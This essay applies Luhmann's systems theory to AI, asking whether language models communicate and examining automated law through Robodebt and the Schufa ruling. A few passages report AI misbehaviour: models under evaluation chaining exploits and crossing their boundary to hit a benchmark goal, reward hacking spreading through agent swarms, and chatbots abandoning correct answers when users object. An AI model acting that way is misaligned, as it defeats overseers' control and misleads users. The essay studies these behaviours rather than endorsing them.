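# Luhmann's theory of function systems and what it says about AI in society

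## Luhmann's theory of society as communication

Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) was a German sociologist who described society as a system made of communication. In his account, people's bodies and minds are outside society rather than parts of it. Modern society consists of several large systems, including the economy, law, politics and science. Each handles one problem for society as a whole, and none ranks above the rest. Sociologists apply the theory to artificial intelligence because defining society by communication, rather than by the human beings who communicate, leaves open whether a machine could take part.

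Luhmann came to sociology late, as Stichweh recounts in *Niklas Luhmann*. He studied law at Freiburg after the war, then worked at an administrative court and in the culture ministry of Lower Saxony. In 1960 he went to Harvard on a stipend and studied with Talcott Parsons, then the best-known American theorist of social systems. In 1968 he became the first professor of the new University of Bielefeld, where he stayed until he retired in 1993.

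Two of his many books frame the theory. *Soziale Systeme* (1984) sets out general concepts for social systems of every size, from a chat between two people to society itself. In her foreword to the English edition, *Social Systems* (1995), Eva Knodt warns readers that the book provides only the instruments for an analysis of modern society. Luhmann presented the analysis itself in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), translated as *Theory of Society*, which covers writing and print, social evolution, and the ways societies have divided themselves up.

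### Communication, and the people outside it

Communication, Luhmann's basic unit of society, is made of three selections: information, utterance and understanding. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary with a foreword by Luhmann, give the example of one person telling another that it is raining today. The information is the rain, selected from everything else the speaker could have mentioned. The utterance is the act of saying so, along with the speaker's reason for saying it, which might be a wish to stay at home. Understanding occurs when the listener distinguishes the information from the utterance.

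The reply shows how the listener understood the remark. "Heavily?" responds to the information, while "You don't want to go, do you?" responds to the utterance. Communication has taken place even if the listener is wrong about the speaker's motive, because the next remark can follow from a misunderstanding. "No, it stopped an hour ago" also counts, since contradicting a claim requires understanding it in some way. A rumbling stomach does not count, because others may draw conclusions from it but do not hold the person responsible for having said something.

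In Luhmann's theory, communication connects replies to remarks, while each participant's thoughts stay in their own mind. A listener may be thinking about lunch, but lunch becomes part of the conversation only when someone mentions it. Likewise, on a larger scale, a buyer's private intentions do not set the price of a thing, and a researcher's hopes for a conference talk do not determine whether colleagues will build on it.

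This is why Luhmann places people in society's environment, his word for everything outside a system. The word implies no judgement about their importance, and Baraldi and colleagues insist that there is no communication without consciousness. Communication does contain "persons", by which Luhmann means the addresses that let a remark have an author and a recipient.

### Autopoiesis, closure and coupling

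Luhmann took his account of how such a system keeps going from biology. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana describes the idea's origin in Telepolis' *The second creation*, a conversation with Bernhard Poerksen. In 1963, Maturana drew a circular diagram in which DNA helps make proteins and proteins, as enzymes, help make DNA. About seven years later he named this circular process autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "make". On this definition, a living cell is a network of molecules whose interactions produce the molecules that make up the network and its boundary.

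Luhmann uses autopoiesis in a more general sense, to mean that a system produces its own elements from its own elements. Communications arise from earlier communications, as an answer arises from a question, a payment from an invoice, and a scientific article from the articles it cites. Molecules and cells last for a while, but a communication is over as soon as it has happened, so society continues only as long as each communication is followed by another. This also lets society change quickly. A human body that finds itself in the desert does not turn into a camel, as Baraldi and colleagues put it, but a conversation can change its subject in a second.

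Operational closure follows from autopoiesis. If communications come only from communications, then a system made of them can continue only through further communication and cannot take in operations from outside. People can communicate about rain, but the rain itself is not a communication and cannot become part of the system. Bergthaller (2019), in an essay on Luhmann and environmental thought, points out that a closed system still depends on its environment. A cell, for example, depends on temperatures and chemicals it cannot control. The wrong ones will kill it, but these conditions do not determine how it builds itself while it lives.

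Closed systems still depend on one another. Structural coupling is a lasting dependence between two systems that disturb each other without sharing operations. Luhmann compared it to resonance, in which the effect of a disturbance depends on the make-up of whatever it disturbs. Bergthaller explains that a singer can shatter a wine glass by hitting the frequency at which the glass itself vibrates, but the same note does nothing to a brick.

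Language couples minds to communication. This coupling is special in the theory because only minds can disturb communication directly. A gas leak, for example, becomes a topic of communication only after someone has smelled it. Systems within society are also coupled, as taxes link politics to the economy and contracts link the economy to law. Contracts are a slight exception to the rule that systems don't share operations, because Baraldi and colleagues grant that the signing of a contract is, for an instant, one event in both systems. Lawyers then ask about obligations, while buyers and sellers move on to the next payment.

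### From estates to function systems

Functional differentiation is the division of modern society into function systems, each of which handles one problem for the whole of society. In *Ten Systems*, Roth and Schütz (2015) compare it with older arrangements by whether the parts of a society are alike and whether they are equal. In a society of tribes or villages, the parts are alike and equal. An imperial centre and its provinces are alike but unequal. The estates of old Europe were different and unequal, while function systems are different but equal.

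Under the estates, birth into a household gave a person only one rank, which governed access to nearly everything else. The upper rank's description of society counted for everybody. By the eighteenth century society had become too complex for this order, partly because print had multiplied what people could read, say and reject. The division that replaced it sorts communications rather than people, so one person may pay rent, sue a neighbour and vote in the same week. Stephen Holmes and Charles Larmore, in the *Translators' Introduction* to Luhmann's *The Differentiation of Society* (1982), quote his remark that the insane asylum is the only system in modern society that still encloses an adult completely.

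The systems are "equal" in that none can do another's work, not in size or wealth. Money can pay for research but cannot make a result true, and scientists cannot end a government crisis by supplying truths. In Bergthaller's reading, this makes modern society more sensitive and less stable than earlier societies. It also leaves society without a top or centre from which anyone could describe the whole with authority.

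Scholars disagree about how many function systems there are. Baraldi and colleagues count ten, including the family. Roth and Schütz place the family among the contested candidates, and they complain that both Luhmann's followers and his critics end their lists with "and so on".

Each function system has a code, a two-valued distinction by which it sorts communication. The code of law is legal/illegal. The code settles what is relevant to a court, while programmes, which are changeable rules, settle which acts are legal. A legislature can rewrite the statutes every year and law remains law, but a court that decided cases by what the parties paid would no longer be practising law. Most function systems also have a medium, something that makes people likely to accept a communication they might otherwise refuse. Money, for example, makes a shopkeeper likely to accept a stranger's request for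 a loaf of bread.

| System | Function | Code | Medium | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Coping with scarcity, now and later | Payment/non-payment | Money | Prices |
| Law | Keeping expectations stable when people disappoint them | Legal/illegal | Law, which Luhmann pairs with power | Statutes, court procedures |
| Politics | Making decisions that bind everyone | Government/opposition | Power | Party platforms, policies |
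| Science | Producing new knowledge | True/untrue | Truth | Theories, methods |

The function of law is to let people hold on to an expectation even when it is disappointed. When someone steals, nobody concludes that the law against theft was mistaken. Science instead makes people ready to give up expectations, so when a prediction fails, a scientist is supposed to change the theory.

### A polluted river

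In 1985 an academy of science asked Luhmann to speak on whether modern society could adjust to ecological dangers. He thought it could not, and he turned the lecture into *Ecological Communication* (1986), which describes how the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education each respond to environmental damage. A polluted river is a simple way to illustrate the book's argument, though the example is not Luhmann's.

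Suppose a dye factory releases solvent into a river and the fish die. Dead fish are not communication, so nothing happens in society until someone communicates about them, for instance when an angler sees them and phones somebody.

Each function system then treats the damage differently. In the economy, it appears only as a cost to someone, such as the price of a treatment plant or a fishing club's lost fees. In law, it appears as a possible breach. If the solvent stayed under the limit in the factory's permit, the discharge was legal, no matter how many fish died. In politics, it is an issue that the opposition can use against the government, perhaps only until the election. Toxicologists may prove that the solvent killed the fish, but their finding does not oblige anyone to pay for anything.

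The systems' responses then trigger one another. A stricter limit raises costs, the costs may close the dye works, and the lost jobs become a political issue that no longer involves the river. The effects can be far out of proportion to their causes. Bergthaller quotes Luhmann's example of a payment to a politician that is economically trivial but enormous as a scandal. No system deals with the river as a whole, because that would require a single code covering fish, wages, permits and votes. Parliament cannot do so either, because courts will apply its new statute by legal criteria and firms will respond to it by calculating costs. This is why Luhmann had doubts about political steering.

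Stichweh recommends the book as an introduction to the theory and also calls it a rather pessimistic diagnosis, in which a society that breaks every problem into separate perspectives will never treat ecological dangers in the concerted way they might require. "Never" seems too strong, since the Rhine is much cleaner today than it was in the early 1970s. A follower of Luhmann can answer that permits, charges and votes happened to push the same way. But one could say that after any success and the opposite after any failure, so the Rhine is better evidence of how the theory classifies events than of whether it is true.

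### Inclusion

Luhmann places people outside society, but courts still hear them and shops still serve them. He calls this inclusion, the way a function system treats someone as relevant. Some people, such as judges and scientists, have a working role and carry out the system's business, while litigants and buyers have a public role, as the people for whom or with whom it is done. The angler takes a public role in law by suing the dye works, and the judge who hears the case takes a public role in the economy when shopping at the supermarket.

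Public roles are in principle open to everyone, and modern ideas of freedom and equality express this openness. Working roles mostly depend on organisations such as firms, courts and universities, which choose their members. Inclusion in one system also guarantees little in another; a good degree, for example, does not secure a good income. But exclusion from one system can lead to exclusion from others. Baraldi and colleagues describe how someone who loses a job can then lose their flat and health insurance, and in extreme cases their children's schooling. Late in life Luhmann visited Brazilian favelas and came to think that whole districts might lie outside the reach of the function systems. Stichweh is wary of this change in Luhmann's thinking and finds that some of those passages read more like the words of a frightened visitor than of a scientist.

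### Maturana's objection

Maturana resisted extending his concept of autopoiesis beyond biology, and he objected to Luhmann's version in particular because it left out human beings. He argued that humans make communications, so autopoiesis does not carry over to society. In a cell, the parts do the producing, since enzymes are molecules that build other molecules. A remark, however, leads to another only when a person hears it and makes one. On this argument, any self-production happens in people, whom Luhmann placed outside society.

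Luhmann replied that communication needs humans but they are not parts of it, much as a cell needs warmth that is not part of the cell. This view has some merit, because a person can make a sound alone, but the sound becomes communication only with someone else's understanding and usually a good deal of earlier talk. A speaker can make the same sound, "yes", to conclude a marriage at a registry office or to order milk in a café, and the communication that came before determines which of these it does.

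But "produce" no longer means what it meant in biology. Enzymes cause new molecules to exist, while earlier remarks only settle what a new sound counts as and don't cause anyone to speak. This weaker relation may be all that sociology needs, and Baraldi and colleagues concede that we can't judge how well autopoiesis explains society from its success in biology. But the weaker relation makes the closure of society depend on a decision about what to count as an element, where Maturana could point to a chemical process.

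The reply also leaves out people's reasons. The theory can trace the angler's phone call into a courtroom or an election campaign, but it does little to explain why this angler phoned when the last ten walked on. Luhmann makes consciousness a condition of communication, but his reply does not settle which properties of consciousness communication requires. Somebody may have to actually experience and mean something, or it may be enough that people keep producing utterances others can understand.

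## Whether AI takes part in communication

Luhmann wrote little about computers, and much of what he wrote was open questions. *„Hello World“* (Harth and Lorenz 2017) collects the main passages from *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997). In one of them, Luhmann calls the computer the only alternative in sight to the coupling between minds and communication, and adds that the consequences would be incalculable. This is a large concession, because everywhere else in the theory only minds can disturb communication directly. Computers might also be able to do so, because some of them already worked in ways that people could not follow, either in thought or in conversation, even afterwards.

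Luhmann also noticed that computers obscure authorship. Someone who types data into a machine does not know what another person will later get out of it, since the machine processes the data in between, and the reader cannot tell whether anyone meant to say anything. Luhmann left open whether working or playing with a computer is communication, and whether sociologists would have to change the concept to include it. He cared less about whether machines would match human consciousness. *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) quotes a passage in which he doubted that this was the right problem and suspected that the computer would win such a contest if society gave it "equal opportunity".

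### Baecker's conditions

In *Who Qualifies for Communication?* (2011), Dirk Baecker, a former student of Luhmann's, developed these remarks into a firmer claim than Luhmann had made. He writes that the next society will drop the idea that only human beings can communicate. He points out that the idea is itself modern, since people in earlier societies also counted gods, spirits and animals among their partners in communication.

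Baecker then asks what a newcomer would need to take part in communication. It must be able to select a message from other possible messages, and he thinks anything that "can do statistics" and revise its expectations can do that. Its messages must refer to earlier and later ones, and the participants must be aware of each other. Awareness is hard to observe, so Baecker follows the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson in looking for error correction. If somebody corrects a mistake because they heard about it, communication is probably going on. Participants must also be independent, which includes being free to turn away and leave. They must be able to tell themselves apart from the communication they are in, and they must be too complex for anyone to fully understand.

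In 2011 Baecker thought computers were probably not yet able to take part in communication. One of his reasons, which came from Luhmann, was that people talk because they don't know something or because they would like someone else not to know it. A computer would therefore have to handle ignorance as well as knowledge.

Language models meet some of these conditions better than the computers of 2011 did. They pick each word from weighted alternatives, and they usually revise an answer when a user points out a mistake. But they sometimes give up a correct answer when a user merely objects, and then the revision is poor evidence of awareness. Independence is harder for them to meet, because a chatbot that has to answer whatever anyone types is not free to leave the conversation.

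### Double contingency

Something is contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, so it could be otherwise. Double contingency arises when two parties could each act otherwise and each knows that the other could too. For example, two strangers reach a narrow doorway together. Each would go if the other waited and wait if the other went, so in pure theory they would stand there forever. In practice, one of them nods, which gives the other something to respond to. Luhmann took the idea of double contingency from Parsons and treated it as the condition from which all communication starts.

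A watch does not put anyone in this position. It shows its owner the time, but the owner doesn't wonder what the watch expects and isn't offended when it runs slow. If it became unpredictable, the owner would have it repaired.

In *Artificial Communication?* (2017), Elena Esposito, a sociologist and co-author of *Unlocking Luhmann*, asks whether an algorithm is more like the watch or the stranger. She begins with the receiver, who only has to believe that somebody has said something for communication to take place. If a man waves a fly away and a neighbour takes it for a goodbye and waves back, communication has taken place. A critic who mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and writes an article about it has also added to communication, although Montale only meant it as a memo.

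The man and the poet at least have thoughts, even if not the ones others ascribe to them. Esposito's example of a partner without thoughts is Luhmann's card file, the boxes of cross-referenced notes he kept for decades. In a 1981 article, partly meant as a joke, Luhmann described communicating with it. A query led him through the links between cards to combinations he had never stored, so the answer did not exist before he asked. Still, everything in the boxes was his own, and Esposito supposes that the file was a partner only for him.

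Robotic toys have much the same limit. Children read their own moods and intentions into a toy's reactions, which Esposito compares to looking in a mirror. People can learn something new from a mirror, such as how they look to others, but the image never does anything on its own. She uses the term "virtual contingency" for what the child meets in the toy, which is the child's own openness seen from outside.

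### Google's borrowed judgement

Esposito argues that learning algorithms on the web go further, because the user who looks into them sees other people. Her main example is PageRank, the method Google first used to order search results in the late 1990s. Rival services had relied on editors and experts to organise the web. Google's founders disregarded a page's content and counted the links to it from other pages, giving more weight to links from pages that many others linked to.

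The definition is circular, since a page ranks high if the pages that link to it rank high. A computer gets round this by first giving every page the same rank, then recalculating until the ranks stop changing. A bakery with one link from a national newspaper can therefore rank above a rival with twenty links from blogs that few people read. Google's engineers did not need to evaluate the bakeries, because they "got everyone else to do it for them", a phrase Esposito quotes from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. What users do with the results then affects later rankings, and so what the next users see.

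Esposito calls the result a "virtual double contingency". The user could have asked something else, and the answer depends on what the user asked. The answer could also have been different, but this contingency comes from the choices of countless other users, not from the program. None of those users was talking to this one or had the resulting list in mind.

PageRank illustrates well where the information comes from, but it is a weaker example of communication. Someone looking for a bakery need not suppose that anyone is telling them anything, and for Esposito that supposition separates communication from reading a watch. She partly concedes this when she writes that understanding no longer refers to the meaning of an utterance, and she leaves open whether to widen the concept of communication or find another.

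She also claims that no algorithm can generate possibilities that are not already implicit in the data people supply. Her evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, with the help of a move that no human would have considered. Lee then won one game with an equally improbable move, and human players rethought their strategies. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned from the rules and from playing itself, and became stronger. Dependence on other users' choices is therefore a feature of search engines and, to a large extent, of language models, but not of algorithms in general.

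### ChatGPT as a partner

In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito (2022) extends the argument to playlists, digital profiles and the right to be forgotten online. She holds that if machines add to social intelligence, it is because people have learned to communicate with them, not because the machines have learned to think like people.

This argument applies better to chatbots than to search results. Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a reply from ChatGPT fits the user's request and circumstances, and that often nobody has put it in that form before. The user is therefore communicating with the algorithm, not with the people who wrote the training texts. People still contribute by producing the training data, tuning the model's behaviour and giving the feedback that directs it. Users credit the model with intelligence because, until now, only intelligent beings gave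 such replies.

Esposito concludes from this that fears of an alien mind that rebels and follows its own desires are groundless, because the machines don't think and have no desires. She does worry about misalignment, meaning that a system carries out a task in a way its user never intended. For example, a system asked how to reduce workplace injuries might propose closing all the factories permanently.

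The factory example somewhat weakens the reassurance. A system can do harm on a large scale without wanting anything, and it may act as well as make proposals. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an incident disclosed in July 2026 in which AI models under evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a narrow benchmark goal, and crossed their intended boundary before human monitors stepped in. It makes little difference to the owner of the computers whether the models wanted to do this. A theory of how replies count as communication provides no particular basis for predicting what a system will do once it can act.

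### What the machine lacks

Zönnchen and his co-authors accept that a person chatting with a language model is communicating, and they use Esposito's concept of virtual double contingency to explain how. But they deny that the model makes sense of anything. In Luhmann's usage, sense is selection against a background of other possibilities, and a system that works with it must be able to distinguish itself from the world outside. It must also be able to apply that distinction to itself, which Luhmann calls re-entry. Scientists, for example, can ask whether their own methods for telling true from untrue are sound, whereas the immune system separates the body's cells from invaders without examining how it does so.

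Zönnchen and colleagues argue that conventional software has no such horizon, because it could not have done anything else. Neural networks are a less simple case, because their training data record choices that a society made and could have made differently, and some of that openness carries over into their output. A language model can also write "Is this step correct?" in the middle of a calculation. Zönnchen and colleagues consider this only the most plausible next piece of text. They are highly skeptical that language models have re-entry or ever will, though they do not rule it out.

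They have arguments for this but no experiment. They also cite research in which a network trained only on the moves of a board game formed an internal representation of the board, which counts against the simplest version of their view. Fenoglio reports that the researcher Jack Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal activity and checked whether the models' reports about themselves changed. Lindsey found that the models had a limited and very unreliable awareness of their own states. This falls far short of re-entry, but it is a reason to treat the matter as something researchers can investigate.

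Lindsey's finding does not trouble Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, because his objection is not about what happens inside the model. He agrees with Esposito that a model's output can enter communication without any understanding behind it. But he thinks she and Luhmann leave out norms, and so cannot explain why some outputs count as correct or justified and others do not. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the notice period is one month when the lease says three, the tenant or the landlord has to find the mistake, and the tenant pays the extra rent. On Fenoglio's account, the model made no commitment that it could break. He holds that only people judge whether an output is right and answer for its consequences, and that an output has no standing until somebody takes it up.

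The complaint about norms is partly unfair to Luhmann, whose account of law is an account of norms. But Luhmann described how norms work and did not try to say what makes a claim justified, so Fenoglio does add something. However, no evidence could count against Fenoglio's view. He says openly that his criterion concerns a position in a human practice, and that no behaviour, however capable, could meet it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

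In *Intelligent or Communicative?*, a favourable review of Esposito's book, D'Ambrosio (2023) disagrees with her, apparently without noticing. He translates Chinese philosophy and confirms from experience that translation software became useful to him after its makers stopped trying to make it understand Chinese. But he concludes that AI is a tool like most others, and he praises the book for keeping our thinking centred on humans. Esposito treats the algorithm as a partner, not just a tool, and works within a theory that places human beings outside society.

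Esposito, Zönnchen and Fenoglio all accept that human conversations with AI are communication of some kind, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ on what the model lacks. For Esposito, it is a perspective of its own; for Zönnchen, the ability to reflect on its own distinctions; and for Fenoglio, any position from which it could owe somebody an answer.

### Exchanges without people

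The case is different when no person takes part in the conversation. Esposito holds that communication requires participants who think, even though it does not consist of their thoughts. Harth and Lorenz quote her earlier claim that sooner or later somebody must understand what the computer says. They regard this as a remnant of the humanism that Luhmann's theory was supposed to have abandoned. They argue that, in Luhmann's account, a message has been understood once another message treats it as a message, and nobody needs to know what anyone is thinking. If an online shop recommends a book and the customer presses the order button, the order is enough to count as understanding. On this view, there seems to be no reason why the customer could not be a program.

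Fenoglio takes the opposite position, that exchanges between models have meaning only if a person interprets them at some stage. Otherwise, Fenoglio argues, they are a "signal-processing pipeline". Oddly, this implies that if two groups of agents exchanged exactly the same messages, and a researcher read one transcript and deleted the other unread, only the first exchange would count as communication. Esposito similarly accepts that books communicate nothing until someone reads them. But unlike an unread book, agents whose messages nobody reads can still spend money or change software. Fenoglio grants that such exchanges may have effects, and denies only that they are communication.

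Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit that opened in January 2026, looked like a chance to watch such exchanges on a large scale. AI agents post and comment there, and people are supposed only to watch. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, David Holtz (2026) analysed its first three and a half days, which included about 6,000 active agents, 14,000 posts and 115,000 comments. The average conversation was barely more than one level of comments deep, and more than nine in ten comments got no reply. When one agent had responded to another, the other responded in turn only about a fifth of the time. Roughly a third of all messages were exact copies of a few popular templates.

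It is also doubtful how much of this the agents did by themselves. Their software activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was giving instructions. Ning Li (2026) used this pattern in *The Moltbook Illusion* and could not trace any of the episodes that had made the forum famous, in which agents seemed to announce their consciousness or start religions, to a clearly autonomous agent. Where a person dictated a post and other people passed it around, the communication was between humans, even though the post appeared under an agent's name.

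In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid had much more control over what the agents saw. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

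Neither Holtz nor Vaid set out to test Luhmann's theory, and this interpretation of their findings is not theirs. For Luhmann, a message builds on an earlier one when it responds to it as something that somebody said, and so distinguishes the information from the act of saying it. Holtz's figures show that long chains were rare on Moltbook, but this does not rule out communication, since the theory sets no minimum length and several thousand comments did get replies. The copied templates are stronger evidence against communication, because an agent that pastes the same text under many posts is not responding to any of them in particular. Judging the rest would require reading the replies to see what they respond to.

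Vaid's result is stronger evidence that one agent's actions change another's, but an agent can influence another without communicating with it. A driver who sees the car in front slip through a toll barrier without paying may do the same, even though the first driver has told the second nothing. Vaid's agents may have learned in this way that cheating was possible. The weak effect of rejection fits that reading, because it suggests that the example mattered more than its rejection. It doesn't prove that reading, since people also understand prohibitions and ignore them. The result also isn't quite Baecker's test of error correction, because the rejection was aimed at the teammate's cheat and not at a mistake by the agent that was watching.

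A proper test of whether an AI agent distinguishes information from utterance would keep the information fixed and change its source. The agent could receive the same warning about a faulty file from a colleague, from a rival who would gain from a delay, and from an automatic log. If it asked the rival about its motives but only checked the log, it would be making that distinction. Harth and Lorenz would then have good reason to call the exchange communication. Fenoglio would still need to know which person was going to read the exchange.

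## AI in the legal system and in science

Courts, welfare offices and scientific conferences can use AI without first deciding whether it communicates. When an official demands money because a computer has flagged a file, the demand is a legal communication, whether or not the computer itself communicates. The question for Luhmann's theory is how a function system changes when machines help apply its code, which in law is the distinction between legal and illegal.

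### Law that answers at once

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, law professors in Toronto, want computers to do much more of this. Their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) describes a legal order in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Suppose a café owner plans to hire riders to deliver her food and wants to know whether they would be employees or contractors. Today she pays a lawyer for an opinion, and a court may disagree with it years later. In Aidid and Alarie's legal order, she would describe the arrangement to a computer and know her obligations before she hired anyone.

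*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Christopher Markou, 2026) sets out the programme in detail before attacking it. The programme's proponents argue partly from fairness, saying that uncertain law favours those who can afford to exploit it, while a rider without a lawyer has to accept what the café offers. They cite studies of how US federal courts decide who counts as an employee, and argue that judges already produce predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Under their proposal, judges would still decide cases, but with better information.

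Aidid and Alarie's evidence that this is feasible comes from US federal tax law. Under the economic substance doctrine, courts can disregard a transaction that changes little except the tax bill. Aidid and Alarie report models that predict the courts' rulings with more than 90% accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how often each side won. If the tax authority won 90% of the cases, predicting that it would win every time would be about as accurate.

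Markou objects that predicting rulings from past ones captures only half of legal reasoning. Courts also extend old categories to cover new facts, and one ruling from a higher court can overturn many earlier ones. He quotes Reuben Binns, who writes that in machine learning new data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". This is a fair point about models that learn from past outcomes, but it is less clearly true of a language model, which can read the new ruling and apply it to the next case. Markou grants that such technical limits may disappear, and his main argument does not depend on them.

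### Choices that move out of the courtroom

Aidid and Alarie reassure critics that computational law uses the same established rules and facts as ordinary law. Markou replies that using them does not make something law. In Luhmann's account, a ruling is legal because it connects to earlier rulings and statutes, and later ones can reinterpret or overturn it. Lawyers use the programmes, which are the rules for applying the legal/illegal code, but they also argue about them. Software could therefore keep sorting acts into legal and illegal after people had lost most of their chances to argue about how it does so. Markou calls this "engineered autopoiesis" and describes four mechanisms that lead to it.

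One effect of using AI in the legal system is that relevant facts are selected earlier. In a courtroom, the parties can dispute whether a fact is relevant. When software assesses benefit claims, its designers have settled much of this beforehand by deciding which data to collect and where to put the cut-off. If the form has no field for unpaid care, the assessment will leave out the days a claimant spends looking after her father.

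Anticipatory observation means that predictions guide people before anyone has decided the case. Markou's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in *State v Loomis* (2016). A judge is free to depart from the score, but departing from it now needs more explanation than following it.

Law also connects with the economy and politics through standard interfaces, such as scores, dashboards and automated compliance reports, which leave out any information that doesn't fit their format. Automation speeds up enforcement, so a social media platform can detect a post, judge it and suspend the account within seconds, then process any appeal with the same software.

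Decision software moves discretion from the caseworker or judge to whoever chooses the training data, sets the threshold and decides how the software handles exceptions. A claimant who appeals against a decision cannot easily challenge the threshold used to make it. Once an agency has organised its work around such software, changing a legal category may also require the agency to replace it and retrain staff.

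Markou calls what gets lost "structured friction", meaning the time, reasons and appeals that stand between an event and its legal consequences. Markou thinks law works through this friction, whereas the usual defence of slow procedure is that legitimacy justifies the delay. When someone breaks a rule, a hearing and a judgment are needed to establish that the offender was wrong rather than the rule. If a road authority's computers raised the speed limit whenever enough drivers broke it, the limits would match the traffic very well but would no longer set a standard for drivers to follow.

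Markou concludes that the legal singularity would no longer be law. He bases his case for resisting it on Gunther Teubner's societal constitutionalism, a theory of how function systems can limit themselves. But he admits that people might still prefer it to law. A rider who could never have afforded an appeal might well prefer it. Markou answers that access to procurement and model design is even more unequal than access to courts. He is probably right about influence over the rules, though the rider may care more about getting an answer.

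A harder problem is that Markou extends his criticism to systems that are accurate, transparent and well governed, so no improvement in those systems could count as evidence against it. Cases can at least test his claim that law has trouble reaching choices made upstream. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and a European ruling on credit scores, neither of which involved a language model. He doesn't work through either case, so the assessment of them here is not his.

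### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give A$500 for every fortnight, so the student would seem to have concealed A$6,500. Recipients had to explain such discrepancies, and anyone who failed to do so owed a debt.

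In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On 11 June 2021 he declared, with the government's consent, that a debt was not valid if it rested solely on income averaging and officials had no other evidence of a steady wage. He also approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds.

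Much of this fits Markou's description. Officials changed how the law applied to hundreds of thousands of people by choosing a formula, and a mismatch in the data led to a demand for money. But lawyers were able to assess the formula. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes a Royal Commission's finding that the social services department's lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in late 2014. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was required. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the scheme. He recalls in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* that he thought it "a simple issue" almost from the beginning.

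The tribunal's rulings helped the people who had appealed and hardly anyone else. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a speech to parliament, Bill Shorten, the responsible minister, cited 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging. The previous government had neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the practice. Shorten was attacking his opponents, but Beach also describes numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the Commission she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were unenforceable.

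Even 424 defeats are only about one for every thousand people affected. Meanwhile the scheme grew. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about four in five of its roughly 1.15 million reviews came after the beginning of 2017, when, in the Commission's view, it had become apparent that the scheme was probably illegal.

Some officials also deceived others, which can be explained without a theory of algorithms. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent MP, summarises the findings of Australia's anti-corruption commission. The commission found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017, and that another misled colleagues during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission.

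The Royal Commission brought thousands of documents to light, and these supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the old settlement and approved a new one, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. The parties settled the new claim, so he did not have to rule on it.

Robodebt supports Markou's view that friction is valuable, because appeals, a class action and a public inquiry exposed the scheme and repaired some of the damage. It gives less support to his claim that such choices are beyond the law's reach, since the tribunal examined the formula and rejected it. The government continued the scheme anyway, as it could have done before computers, but software let it raise debts far faster than people could appeal against them. Markou could reply that Robodebt was an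 easy case, since anyone can check a division, and that a model with billions of parameters would be much harder to challenge. If he is right, a scheme that used such a model could take even longer to end than Robodebt, which continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

Markou wants people to be able to contest a system's design as well as its decisions. He also proposes a "right to a second system", so that an appeal does not just run the same software again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) similarly recommends that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body audit automated decisions. It also recommends that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security. This is the least technical of these proposals, and it might have helped the most, because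 claimants could then have used earlier successful cases to support their own.

### The Schufa score

Schufa is a German credit agency whose scores estimate how likely people are to make their payments. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from Schufa, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. Schufa disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

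This argument mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that computing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to.

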